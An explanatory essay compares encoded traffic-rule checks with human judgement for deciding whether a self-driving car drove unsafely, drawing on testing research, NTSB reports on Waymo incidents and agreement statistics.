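# Traffic rules or human judgement: deciding whether a self-driving car acted unsafely

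## What it means to judge a drive unsafe

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Developers test these cars in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads, and investigators review recorded drives after a crash or a complaint. Both have to decide whether the car behaved unsafely. They can use a program that compares the drive with machine-readable traffic rules, or have people watch the drive and judge it. The two methods can give opposite answers about the same few seconds of driving.

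*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving software, starts with an incident in Austin, Texas. A scooter rider in the bike lane fell onto the road in front of a car belonging to Waymo, a driverless taxi company. The car swerved into the lane on its left, nearly crossed into opposing traffic, and missed the rider. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov posted the footage as an example of the technology's safety benefits, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video*. Chang and colleagues use the incident as an example of conflicting objectives, since the car could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider.

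### Illegal, dangerous, at fault

Whether the swerve was unsafe depends on whether "unsafe" means illegal, dangerous, or the car's fault.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a driver on a road with marked lanes must stay "as nearly as practical entirely within a single lane" and may leave it only when the move is safe. A driver may also go left of the centre of the road to get around an obstruction, but must yield to oncoming vehicles that pose an immediate hazard. The swerve was therefore probably lawful if the left lane was clear. A program that tests only whether the car stayed in its lane would still record a violation. The lane-keeping measure in *ScenicRules* counts the moments when any part of the car is outside its lane, so its count for this drive would be above zero.

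Whether a drive was dangerous depends on what could have happened and what the alternatives were. Staying in the lane might have meant hitting the rider, while swerving brought the car nearer to oncoming traffic. Evasive moves can also go wrong. Waymo's *the very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a human test driver who reacted quickly to avoid a collision he expected and so contributed to a different one. How long a car stays in the wrong place matters too. Government Technology reported Waymo's explanation of a drive in San Francisco, where a robotaxi moved into the oncoming lane to get around what might have been a fallen person and then stayed there, in the company's words, "for longer than necessary". The reason for entering the lane was much the same as in Austin, but it does not justify the extra time.

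Fault concerns who caused the situation. Nothing in the accounts of the Austin case suggests that the car caused the fall, so few people would blame it for the emergency, though they might have blamed it for a bad response. Some researchers now assign fault by the geometry of the collision. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, a collision is not the tested car's fault if the car was standing still, and usually not if another vehicle hit it from behind. It is the car's fault if the car drove into something stationary or closed in on something ahead. If the Waymo car had struck the rider lying in the road, it would have been at fault under these criteria, because they leave out how the rider came to be there.

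The answers differ more in two incidents from January 2026, both described in preliminary accounts by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) covers the first. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, emphasised the lack of harm in a statement about the Austin incidents quoted by Education Week (2026): "There have been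 no collisions in the events in question". His statement addresses harm but not legality, and it only partly addresses danger, because children were boarding. As for fault, the car had stopped correctly before a person gave it the wrong answer.

In the second incident, by contrast, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old while driving below the speed limit. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone when she ran out between two stopped vehicles. It braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries. A program that checked the speed limit would have found no violation, although the same speed would have been a violation forty feet further back, in the adjacent 15 mph zone. Compliance with the limit does not establish whether a careful driver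 would have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. When the NTSB published its two accounts in March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause of either incident.

People who judge drives do not always keep these questions separate. Chang and colleagues examined a scenario in which several pedestrians came close to the car. Most human judges wanted the car to hold its course, but the default rules favoured moving away. The researchers suspect that the judges were considering who had created the problem.

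### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is the program or person that decides whether observed behaviour passes or fails a test. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. For some software the oracle is trivial. To test a program that squares numbers, for example, the tester can enter 7 and check that the output is 49. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) uses "oracle assumption" for the belief that such an oracle is always readily available. The oracle problem arises when this belief is false, because no oracle exists or using one would take too many resources.

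Driving is hard to judge, partly because nobody can write down the right behaviour for every scenario. In testing, a scenario combines a road layout with its other road users and conditions. Chang and colleagues calculate that with no more than three other road users around the car, there are over a million combinations of who they are, where they are and what they are doing, even before speeds and distances are varied. Many scenarios also allow several acceptable responses, and bad driving can still produce a good result. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that drives through a green light without changing speed. It may have responded properly to the light, or it may have been driving recklessly and been lucky.

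Barr and colleagues define an ideal oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. They add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. When no specification or automatic check is available, the last resort is a human, who relies on informal norms and expectations and whose time is expensive. This has not changed much. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) called the oracle problem an open challenge that requires humans to define the oracle, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) repeats the description.

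### Collision checks and their limits

One way around the problem is to look only for failures so obvious that they need no specification. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. In ordinary software it detects program crashes, and in driving tests the equivalent detects collisions. At each moment of a simulated drive, the program compares the outlines of the vehicles, and the car fails if two of them touch or overlap. A similar check reports a car that leaves its lane. Such oracles are easy to apply and require little interpretation of the law. For a time, almost no others existed. According to *scenoRITA* (2021), earlier studies mostly used a single oracle each, either for collisions or for lane keeping, and so missed faults such as driving between two lanes for too long.

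A collision check can miss a lot of unsafe driving. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) called it a "weak oracle" and pointed out that a car could run the red light at every junction and still pass if it hit nothing. They wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in a form that a program could check and tested Apollo, open driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. Apollo broke 14 of the laws. *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* (2021) checked Apollo and a second open system, Autoware, against 28 rules on crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections, and reported 19 violations. Seven of these could lead to a severe risk of hitting a pedestrian or blocking traffic. A collision check would register those hazards only if someone happened to be in the way during the test.

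A collision check can also be too harsh. Li and colleagues object to tests in which another vehicle cuts in so suddenly that no car with ordinary brakes could avoid it. The tested car crashes and fails the test, though it was not responsible for the crash.

Researchers responded to both complaints by adding checks to their oracles. Simulator studies such as *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) now check for red-light, stop-sign and speeding violations as well as collisions. Outside the simulator, researchers for *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) put a traffic-law monitor in the boot of real automated vehicles at a Chinese national competition. Twenty driving systems drove on real roads among virtual traffic, and experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported.

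However, even with more checks, different oracles can give different verdicts on the same driving program. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) scored 474 driving programs by students on an online course with three existing oracles: the course's grading rubric, the rules of a driving competition and Apollo's built-in checks. One pair of oracles ranked the programs in a broadly similar order, but the other two pairs correlated only moderately, so a program's rank depended a good deal on which oracle was used.

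### False alarms and misses

An encoded rule is a traffic rule written precisely enough for a program to decide whether a recorded drive broke it. A rule check is a program that applies one or more encoded rules and reports violations. This precision usually requires a threshold, a number that makes a vague rule testable. In *scenoRITA*, for instance, a lane change is unsafe if it takes longer than about five seconds. Raters are people who judge a drive for safety or reasonableness. There are four possible outcomes when a rule check's result is compared with their verdict.

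| | Raters consider the drive safe | Raters consider the drive unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule check reports a violation** | False alarm | Agreement that something was wrong |
| **Rule check passes the drive** | Agreement that nothing was wrong | Miss |

The scooter case is a false alarm if the rule is "stay in your lane" with no exceptions and the raters approve of the swerve. Running red lights without a crash is a miss if the only rule is "do not collide". Both terms treat the human verdict as the standard, but this is just a naming convention, and raters can be wrong.

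Barr and colleagues put the same distinction in logical terms. An oracle is sound if everything it passes is acceptable, and complete if it passes everything that is acceptable. A miss breaks soundness and a false alarm breaks completeness, and in general no oracle can have both properties. Both errors also occur when testing other software. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies of AI-written oracles, of which 38 mention oracles too loose to catch the faults they should and 11 mention oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. The difference may only mean that researchers notice or report one kind of error more readily.

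The simplest summary of the table is the share of agreement, which is the share of drives on which the rule check and the raters give the same verdict. However, two judges who paid no attention to the drives would still agree on some of them by chance. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

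*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One finds 6 abnormal and the other finds the same 6 and 3 more, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. If each had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

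The correction matters most when one verdict is rare, as "unsafe" is in ordinary driving. Suppose a rule check flags 10 drives in 1,000 and the raters object to 10 different ones. They agree on 98% of drives but never on which ones are unsafe, and kappa is slightly below zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a real case of high agreement with a kappa near zero, in which raters reached 97% agreement on one item with a kappa of 0.027.

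Kappa does not show the direction of the disagreements. If a rule check takes the place of the second obstetrician and a rater takes the place of the first, the three extra findings are false alarms, but if the two are swapped, those findings are misses. Kappa is 0.69 in both cases, although a false alarm may take up an engineer's afternoon and a miss may put a dangerous car on the road. A study that reports only one figure for agreement therefore omits the information a safety reviewer most needs.

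### Four positions

There are four main proposals for the oracle, which decides whether a drive was unsafe. Supporters of encoded traffic rules want a program to apply the law to every drive in the same way, using thresholds that anyone can inspect. Supporters of human judgement want raters to decide, because people can weigh circumstances that the rule-writers did not foresee. A third group would compare the car with a careful-driver model, which calculates what an attentive, competent human driver would have done in the same situation. The last group would keep the rules but rank them by importance in a rulebook, so that a car may leave its lane to avoid hitting a fallen rider.

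## The case for encoded traffic rules

Supporters of encoded rules point out that traffic law already sets a standard for driving. Legislators and courts have refined it over decades, and human drivers have to follow it. Sun and colleagues call existing law the "gold standard" for road safety until somebody writes new laws for self-driving cars. On this view, testers can use the law as their definition of safe driving and only need to put it into a form that a program can apply to a drive.

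Such a program has practical advantages over a panel of raters. It always gives the same verdict on the same data, and it costs little to run. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 driving programs in 5,800 simulated scenes each, and automatic checks judged all 98,600 drives. A person who spent a minute on each drive would have needed more than 1,600 hours. According to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Waymo reported over 14 million robotaxi trips on real roads in 2025, which is more than any panel could watch.

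Encoded rules are also open to inspection. Anyone who disputes a verdict can look up the condition and threshold behind it and trace the rule to a statute. Researchers can also offer a guarantee for a checking program that nobody can match for a human rater. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, describes rule checkers by Albert Rizaldi and others that come with a mathematical proof that no programming error will make them miss a violation.

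The most direct safety argument is that a rule check catches unlawful driving, such as running a red light, even when nobody was in the way.

### From statute to formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) sets out a four-step method for encoding traffic law and applies it to German motorways. Its rule on following distance is a good example, because the law requires only a sufficient distance to the vehicle ahead, while a program needs that distance in metres.

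The researchers first extracted each rule from legal sources. For the gap, they used section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation (StVO) and a provision of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries base their own laws on. For other rules, they also drew on court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers.

Next, the researchers restate the rule concretely in ordinary language. Section 4(1) covers both the distance between vehicles and when a driver may brake, so they split it into two rules. Under their distance rule, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or more of them suddenly stop. The one exception is that if another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore it. Because this version is still in plain words, lawyers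 can check that it agrees with the law for human drivers.

The researchers then define predicates, which are statements about the traffic that are either true or false at a given moment. The distance rule needs four:

- Two vehicles are in the same lane if they have at least one occupied lane in common.
- A vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is farther along the road than the car's front bumper.
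- A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the car's, and is heading towards the car's side.
- The car is keeping a safe distance if the gap is larger than a calculated minimum.

A program can work out all four predicates from a map and each vehicle's position, speed and heading over time. The definitions can also be reused in other rules. For example, the researchers' rule against needless braking contains three of the four.

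Finally, they combine the predicates in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, at some time or within a time limit. With the predicates' names shortened, the safe-distance rule is:

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cutting in ∧ P ( ¬cutting in ) ) ⇒ safe distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the past three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The rule requires the car to keep a safe distance at every moment from any vehicle in front of it in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the past three seconds.

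The inner bracket identifies the start of the cut-in, when the vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment ago. If the formula referred only to cutting in, a vehicle that straddled the lane marking for ten seconds would keep renewing the allowance, and the car behind could stay too close the whole time.

The program evaluates the formula separately for each vehicle within sensor range. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles against their motorway rules and found that most broke at least one rule.

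### The safe-distance calculation

The minimum gap depends on how far each vehicle travels before it stops. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* needs *v*² / 2*a* metres. The car behind also covers some ground before it starts to brake. The required gap is therefore the car's reaction distance plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the vehicle ahead:

required gap = *v*(car) × reaction time + *v*(car)² / (2 × *a*(car)) − *v*(ahead)² / (2 × *a*(ahead))

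Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car can brake at up to 10 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at up to 10.5 m/s², and that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds. The car covers 30 × 0.3 = 9 metres before it brakes and 900 / 20 = 45 metres while braking, for a total of 54 metres. The vehicle ahead stops after about 900 / 21 = 42.9 metres, so the required gap is 54 − 42.9, or about 11.1 metres. A gap of 10 metres violates the rule, unless the vehicle ahead began to cut in during the past three seconds.

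Eleven metres is very little at that speed. The gap is so short mostly because the calculation assumes a computer's reaction time rather than a person's. The survey by Manas and colleagues mentions a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which would give 54 metres here. Supporters of encoded rules can count this disagreement in their favour, because someone who finds 11 metres too short can name the assumption to change and calculate the new gap. A rater's feeling that a car was too close gives an engineer much less to work with.

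### Degree of violation

The safe-distance formula gives only a yes or a no, so if the required gap is 11.1 metres, it treats gaps of 10 metres and 2 metres alike. Some versions of temporal logic also measure how far a drive is from the limit. Sun and colleagues use one called signal temporal logic. In their example, a car must stay below 80 km/h and reaches 85 km/h at its fastest, so the degree of violation is 5. The same subtraction for distance shows that the car at 10 metres is 1.1 metres short of the required gap and the car at 2 metres is 9.1 metres short.

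A few conventions extend this to whole drives and longer rules. If a condition must always hold, the worst moment of the drive determines the score. If two conditions must both hold, the worse score counts, and if either one is enough, the better one does. Each drive then gets one score per rule.

Testers use this number to look for failures. Sun and colleagues' program generates random scenarios, runs them, keeps those in which the car came closest to breaking a law, and alters them slightly for the next round. With only a yes-or-no result, the program could not distinguish a near-violation from a drive that came nowhere near one. Investigators can use the number too. Manas and colleagues give the example of a log entry recording that a car crossed its lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle.

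Reporting how far a car broke a rule partly addresses the complaint that rule checks treat trivial and serious breaches alike. But the sizes of breaches of different rules still can't be compared directly, because 5 km/h too fast and 1.1 metres too close are in different units. The danger of a breach also depends on who was nearby, not only on its size.

### What rule checks have found

Apollo broke 14 Chinese traffic laws in Sun and colleagues' 2022 tests, including the rule for yellow lights, which shows how the researchers turned a law into a check. Under Article 38 of the Chinese regulations, vehicles that have already crossed the stop line when the light turns yellow may continue. The article does not specify how quickly they must do so, or what a driver just short of the line should do. The researchers added both requirements. A car at the line must be moving within two time steps,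 and a car slightly before the line must come almost to a stop within three.

In one test, Apollo reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but rushed through the yellow light and caused an accident. It also broke the rules on turn signals. None of those turn-signal tests ended in an accident, so a check for collisions alone would have passed them all.

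The search produced 173 tests in which Apollo broke a law and had an accident, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with the newer version 6.0. The newer version also broke more laws. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a machine-learning model in version 6.0, which made the car drive more aggressively. A fixed set of rules makes two versions easy to compare, which helps developers notice a change for the worse before they release an update. However, some of the violations were merely inefficient. Apollo sometimes stood still at a green light, and the rule check reported this along with the dangerous cases.

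Later tools find violations faster. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made Apollo break all ten laws they tested, in an average of 5.1 minutes per law. The best older tool in their comparison made Apollo break nine, at 9.0 minutes per law. Part of the gain came from grouping laws that concern the same stretch of road. For example, crossing on yellow and crossing on red both happen at the stop line, so one search can serve for both.

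Searches like these look for the conditions in which software fails. They show that a violation is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary traffic.

The competition test in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* was also designed to provoke violations. Its 20 driving systems, all from research institutions, faced 15 scenarios that combined road markings with virtual vehicles. Of these, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, for example by crossing a double yellow line or changing lanes over a solid white one. More than half failed to give way to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without lights, or to pedestrians on crosswalks. The same behaviour could have been serious in real traffic.

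The experts confirmed these violations, which is good evidence that the traffic-law monitor applied the law correctly. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a confirmed violation can still be harmless, and confirming the reported cases does not reveal any that the monitor failed to detect.

*TrafficSignBench* gives the clearest evidence that ordinary test scores can hide rule-breaking. Smirnova and colleagues wrote checks for 34 signs from the Russian traffic rules. Most of these signs have equivalents in other countries, ranging from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey. The researchers built scenes in which obeying the sign required a decision. In some, the shortest route led into a prohibited street, but a longer legal route was available. In others, the tested car reached a junction just as a line of cars arrived on the main road.

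The researchers tested planners, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. A drive counted as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. The eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of drives. The table compares two of them with a version of PlanT-2 that the researchers retrained on examples of lawful driving.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed sign and reached destination |
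|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 73.7% | 21.0% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2, original | 56.1% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, retrained | 74.8% | 12.0% | 72.3% |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner, but it had the lowest success rate when obeying signs also counted. It arrived almost as often as the retrained PlanT-2, so a test that measured only arrivals would have rated the two about the same. Collision rates were more informative, since across nine planners, those with fewer collisions generally did better on the combined measure. But for signs that restrict the route, such as "no entry", the two measures were almost unrelated, presumably because a car can drive down a forbidden street without hitting anything.

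The standard planners had no explicit information about traffic rules, so their low scores are weaker evidence about the state of the technology than they might seem. Retraining solved much of the problem. The retrained PlanT-2 obeyed the sign in 96.6% of drives, and in most of its remaining failures it obeyed the sign but did not arrive. When the researchers hid the signs' identity from it, its success rate in a smaller set of scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had learned to respond to the signs and not just to drive more cautiously.

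Rule checks also made this retraining possible. Eight rule-following planners drove through 23,200 training scenes, and only drives that reached the destination without breaking the rule could become training examples. Human raters could hardly have sorted through so many drives. The test is still narrow, because each scene mainly concerns one sign, and the planners receive the sign's meaning directly rather than recognising it through a camera.

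### Translation by language models

Encoding traffic laws by hand requires people who understand both law and logic, and they have to repeat the work whenever a law changes or a car is used somewhere with different laws. Researchers have therefore used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to do some of the encoding.

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, asked several language models to translate traffic rules into temporal logic. The best, GPT-4, translated 73% correctly when it worked step by step and 44% when it did not. Most of its mistakes involved logical connectives, which do not always match the words of a rule. A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs "or" in logic, since a car is never at both at once. GPT-4 translated that rule correctly, but the weaker open models did not.

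The researchers had also simplified some of the rules by hand. German law requires drivers to choose a speed at which they can keep the vehicle under control, and the researchers replaced such wording with a requirement to stay below the speed limit. The new version is easy to translate, but it is a different rule, because a car on an icy road can be well under the limit and still out of control.

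*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. The rules kept their original legal phrasing, including its ambiguities. GPT-4.1 translated 60% of them correctly when given 19 worked examples, and 75% when given no examples but told to identify who must or must not do what, describe the road scene, and only then write the logic. With only 20 rules, that is a gain of three correct translations. Describing the scene helps because legal texts leave out what every driver knows, such as that a solid line can separate opposing traffic and that overtaking usually means changing lanes.

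Before a program can apply a law, it also has to determine when the law is relevant. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* tested this with 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law and a list of 227 labels for road features, vehicles and conditions. An untrained model found 96% of the labels that applied to a provision, but only 19% of the labels it proposed were right. It tended to add "intersection" to any law that mentioned traffic lights. After the researchers trained a set of prompts, one for each label, the model still found 95% of the correct labels, and 76% of the labels it proposed were right.

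In the same study, the researchers then had the model list what a car must and must not do in each scene. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the researchers' own. The model scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the scores of the best alternative method. Word overlap is only a rough measure of legal accuracy, because leaving out a single "not" reverses the meaning of an answer but barely changes its score.

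The highest figure comes from Huang, Dai and colleagues, in *Facilitating Logical Flaw Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems Through LLM-Empowered Oracle Generation*. Their system used language models to write 55 working checks from the traffic laws of four countries and regions, and these detected violations with 95.5% accuracy. The checks also exposed seven previously unknown flaws in each of two later versions of Apollo. This result is compatible with the 75% in Zin and colleagues' test, which assessed whether each translated rule was correct, while Huang and colleagues measured how accurately the finished checks detected violations. A check with a faulty exception will still give the right answer on every drive where the exception does not come up.

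The lower figures probably understate what current models can do, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the model in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* was small. But a mistake in an encoded rule is worse than a single mistake by a rater, because the program will repeat it on every drive where the rule applies, so someone with legal knowledge still has to read the result. One alternative in Manas and colleagues' survey is for legal experts to write the rules in a restricted form of English, which an ordinary program then converts into logic in a fixed way. This removes the language model's errors but returns much of the work to the experts.

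### Vague laws and exceptions

The most common objection to encoded rules is that traffic law is too vague and has too many exceptions for a program to apply. Supporters have replies to both points.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to judge cases without enough evidence. Usually nobody can establish afterwards whether a driver was 10 or 12 metres behind another car. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, which makes a precise rule usable. Courts have also already made many vague rules more specific, for example in the 20 rulings on the solid white line.

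*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, encodes a second set of rules, for junctions, and lists the legal sources after each one. Legal specialists at the University of Würzburg supported the work. Under the traffic-light rule, a car may not cross on yellow if it could have stopped before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². The paper cites the StVO, two passages of a legal commentary and four court decisions for this rule. A critic who thinks the rule misstates German law can check the cited sources.

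The legal sources do not settle everything, though. The researchers describe the 4 m/s² threshold as a "user-defined" parameter, along with the three seconds a car must wait at a stop sign. The legal test is whether the driver could reasonably have stopped, and the researchers chose the number used to decide that. A court can find that one driver braked too late without setting a limit for all drivers. The threshold can therefore be inspected, but it does not have legal authority.

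Sun and colleagues could express 57 of the 60 relevant provisions in the Chinese regulations as formulas in their language, although for many of them they first had to choose an interpretation. One of the three exceptions was a duty to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff, which they considered too vague. They could test only 24 of the 60, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings, so vagueness was a smaller obstacle than the limits of the simulator.

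As for exceptions, the reply is to encode them too. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where a driver breaks a rule that does apply. Their example begins with the rule that a car at a red light must stop before the line. German law also requires drivers to make way for an ambulance, and this may mean crossing the line. So they add an alternative:

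G ( at junction ∧ red light ⇒ ( stopped before line ) ∨ ( priority vehicle behind ∧ crosses line ) )

The symbol ∨ means "or". A car that crosses the line to let an ambulance through now complies with the rule, whereas the original version would have raised a false alarm. The three-second allowance after a cut-in works similarly. A programmer could handle the Austin scooter case the same way, by letting a car leave its lane when a person is lying ahead and the next lane is clear.

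Coded exceptions cover only situations that somebody has thought of, and they can introduce new errors. The ambulance clause doesn't limit how far the car may go beyond the line or require it to look for crossing traffic, so other rules would have to do both. Exceptions can also be as vague as the rules they modify. In an example from Manas and colleagues' survey, a car may cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution", and a program would need another threshold to decide what counts as caution. When two rules conflict and neither has an exception for the other, the rule-writers also have to decide which takes priority.

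The reply to the objection is therefore strong for individual rules but much weaker for traffic law as a whole. Researchers have encoded rules for distances on motorways and for stopping at traffic lights, with legal help. But the same survey describes encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction, and keeping it up to date, as "daunting". The junction rules of Maierhofer and colleagues leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assume that the car has an unobstructed view. These omissions matter because pedestrians and cyclists have the least protection in a collision, and a blocked view is one of the main reasons careful drivers slow down.

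## The case for human judgement

Supporters of human judgement think legislators had a good reason to word traffic law vaguely. Nobody can foresee every situation on the road, so the law leaves part of the decision to the driver at the time and to a court afterwards. Supporters of encoded rules treat the vague wording as a gap that a threshold can fill, but on the human-judgement view, a program that replaces a "sufficient" distance with 11.1 metres applies a different standard from the one in the law.

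Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Ethics of automated vehicles* with examples from British law. Some offences, such as speeding, are easy to encode because a prosecutor needs only the car's speed and the limit to prove them. But the Road Traffic Act 1988 also makes it an offence to drive without "due care and attention" or without "reasonable consideration" for other people. To judge due care, a court compares the driver with a competent and careful one, taking into account the circumstances the driver knew about or should have known about. Someone who drives at the speed limit in bad weather can therefore still commit an offence.

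### Departures from the letter of the law

Circumstances can also excuse a breach. Driving on a footpath is an offence under the same Act, but a court cannot convict a driver who did it to save a life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency". There is very little case law on what counts as such an emergency, so a rule-writer would have little basis for encoding the exception.

The Law Commission of England and Wales asked the public and the industry whether self-driving cars should ever mount the pavement or exceed the speed limit, and received 178 responses. According to Reed and colleagues, most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow this at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, but only about a third would allow it as a way to keep traffic moving. A minority would never let a car mount the pavement.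 Some respondents rejected speeding completely, while others would accept it for a few seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived.

Many more respondents accepted mounting the kerb for one reason than for another, which supports the case for human judgement. A check that detects only a wheel on the pavement cannot distinguish between those reasons. But the respondents also disagreed with one another, so a panel of raters might not give a clear answer.

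Police officers also use discretion when they enforce traffic rules. They ignore many small breaches or give a warning, and they never see most of the others. A rule check can report every breach in a self-driving car's recordings, which makes it stricter than the law has ever been in practice for human drivers.

### The public's claim to decide

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with self-driving cars whether or not they want to. Reed and colleagues argue that the public should therefore help decide what behaviour is acceptable. Otherwise manufacturers will decide, and cars of different brands may behave differently in the same emergency.

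However, Reed and colleagues want legislators to consult the public and then adopt an "ethical goal function", a formula that sets how much weight the car gives to each kind of harm or benefit. The car would use it to choose between, say, staying on the road and mounting the kerb. Reed and colleagues do not propose that raters should judge each drive, and they deny that an AI system can learn human values from people's feedback. Their argument therefore supports human judgement over the letter of the law, but gives less support to the methods researchers use to collect judgements. Most of those methods rely on students, trained raters or safety drivers, who may not share the wider public's views.

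### Ratings on a scale

The simplest method is to show people a drive and ask them to score it. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella did this in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021) to find out which measurements of a drive match people's opinion of it. They started with research on human drivers, such as studies of how tiredness or phone calls affect driving, and extracted 126 metrics from 281 papers. These metrics included average speed and variation in the car's position within its lane.

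They kept 26 metrics for their experiment. The simulator had only one car, so they left out metrics that involve other vehicles or pedestrians. They then asked 63 people with driving licences to watch clips of 10 to 15 seconds and rate the driving on a five-point scale from "very low" to "excellent". A driving program called DAVE-2 controlled the car in some clips, and deliberately damaged versions of it did in others.

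The table gives the correlation between some of the metrics and the average rating. A value of −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which ratings fall as the metric rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Metric | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
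| Greatest distance from lane centre | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.64 | −0.47 |
| Number of crashes | n/a | −0.55 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Average speed | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Average steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Across all tracks, 13 of the 26 metrics correlated with the ratings to a statistically significant degree, and 25 did on at least one track. The best metric, average distance from the lane centre, accounts for about 41% of the variation in ratings (0.64 squared), so it is useful but far from a substitute for the raters. One threshold may not suit every road, because a larger average steering angle went with worse ratings on the gentle lake track and better ratings on the winding jungle track, although the jungle result comes from only 21 clips.

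Jahangirova and colleagues then used the metrics to build automatic oracles. Each oracle set a limit for one or more metrics and raised an alarm if the car exceeded any limit. No oracle used all 26 metrics, and using more than seven brought no improvement. The researchers chose the limits using DAVE-2 and tested them on a different driving program, Chauffeur, and on 33 altered versions of it. None of the altered versions crashed or crossed a line, so a collision or lane check would have passed them all.

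An oracle with one metric detected 1 of the 33. With two metrics, the best oracle detected all 33, but it raised alarms on 7% of road sections when the unaltered Chauffeur was driving. With seven metrics, one oracle detected 24 and raised no alarms on the unaltered Chauffeur. These are the best results from 28 combinations of metrics and settings, and a tester would not know in advance which combination to choose. With a stricter setting, the two metrics that had detected all 33 detected only 2.

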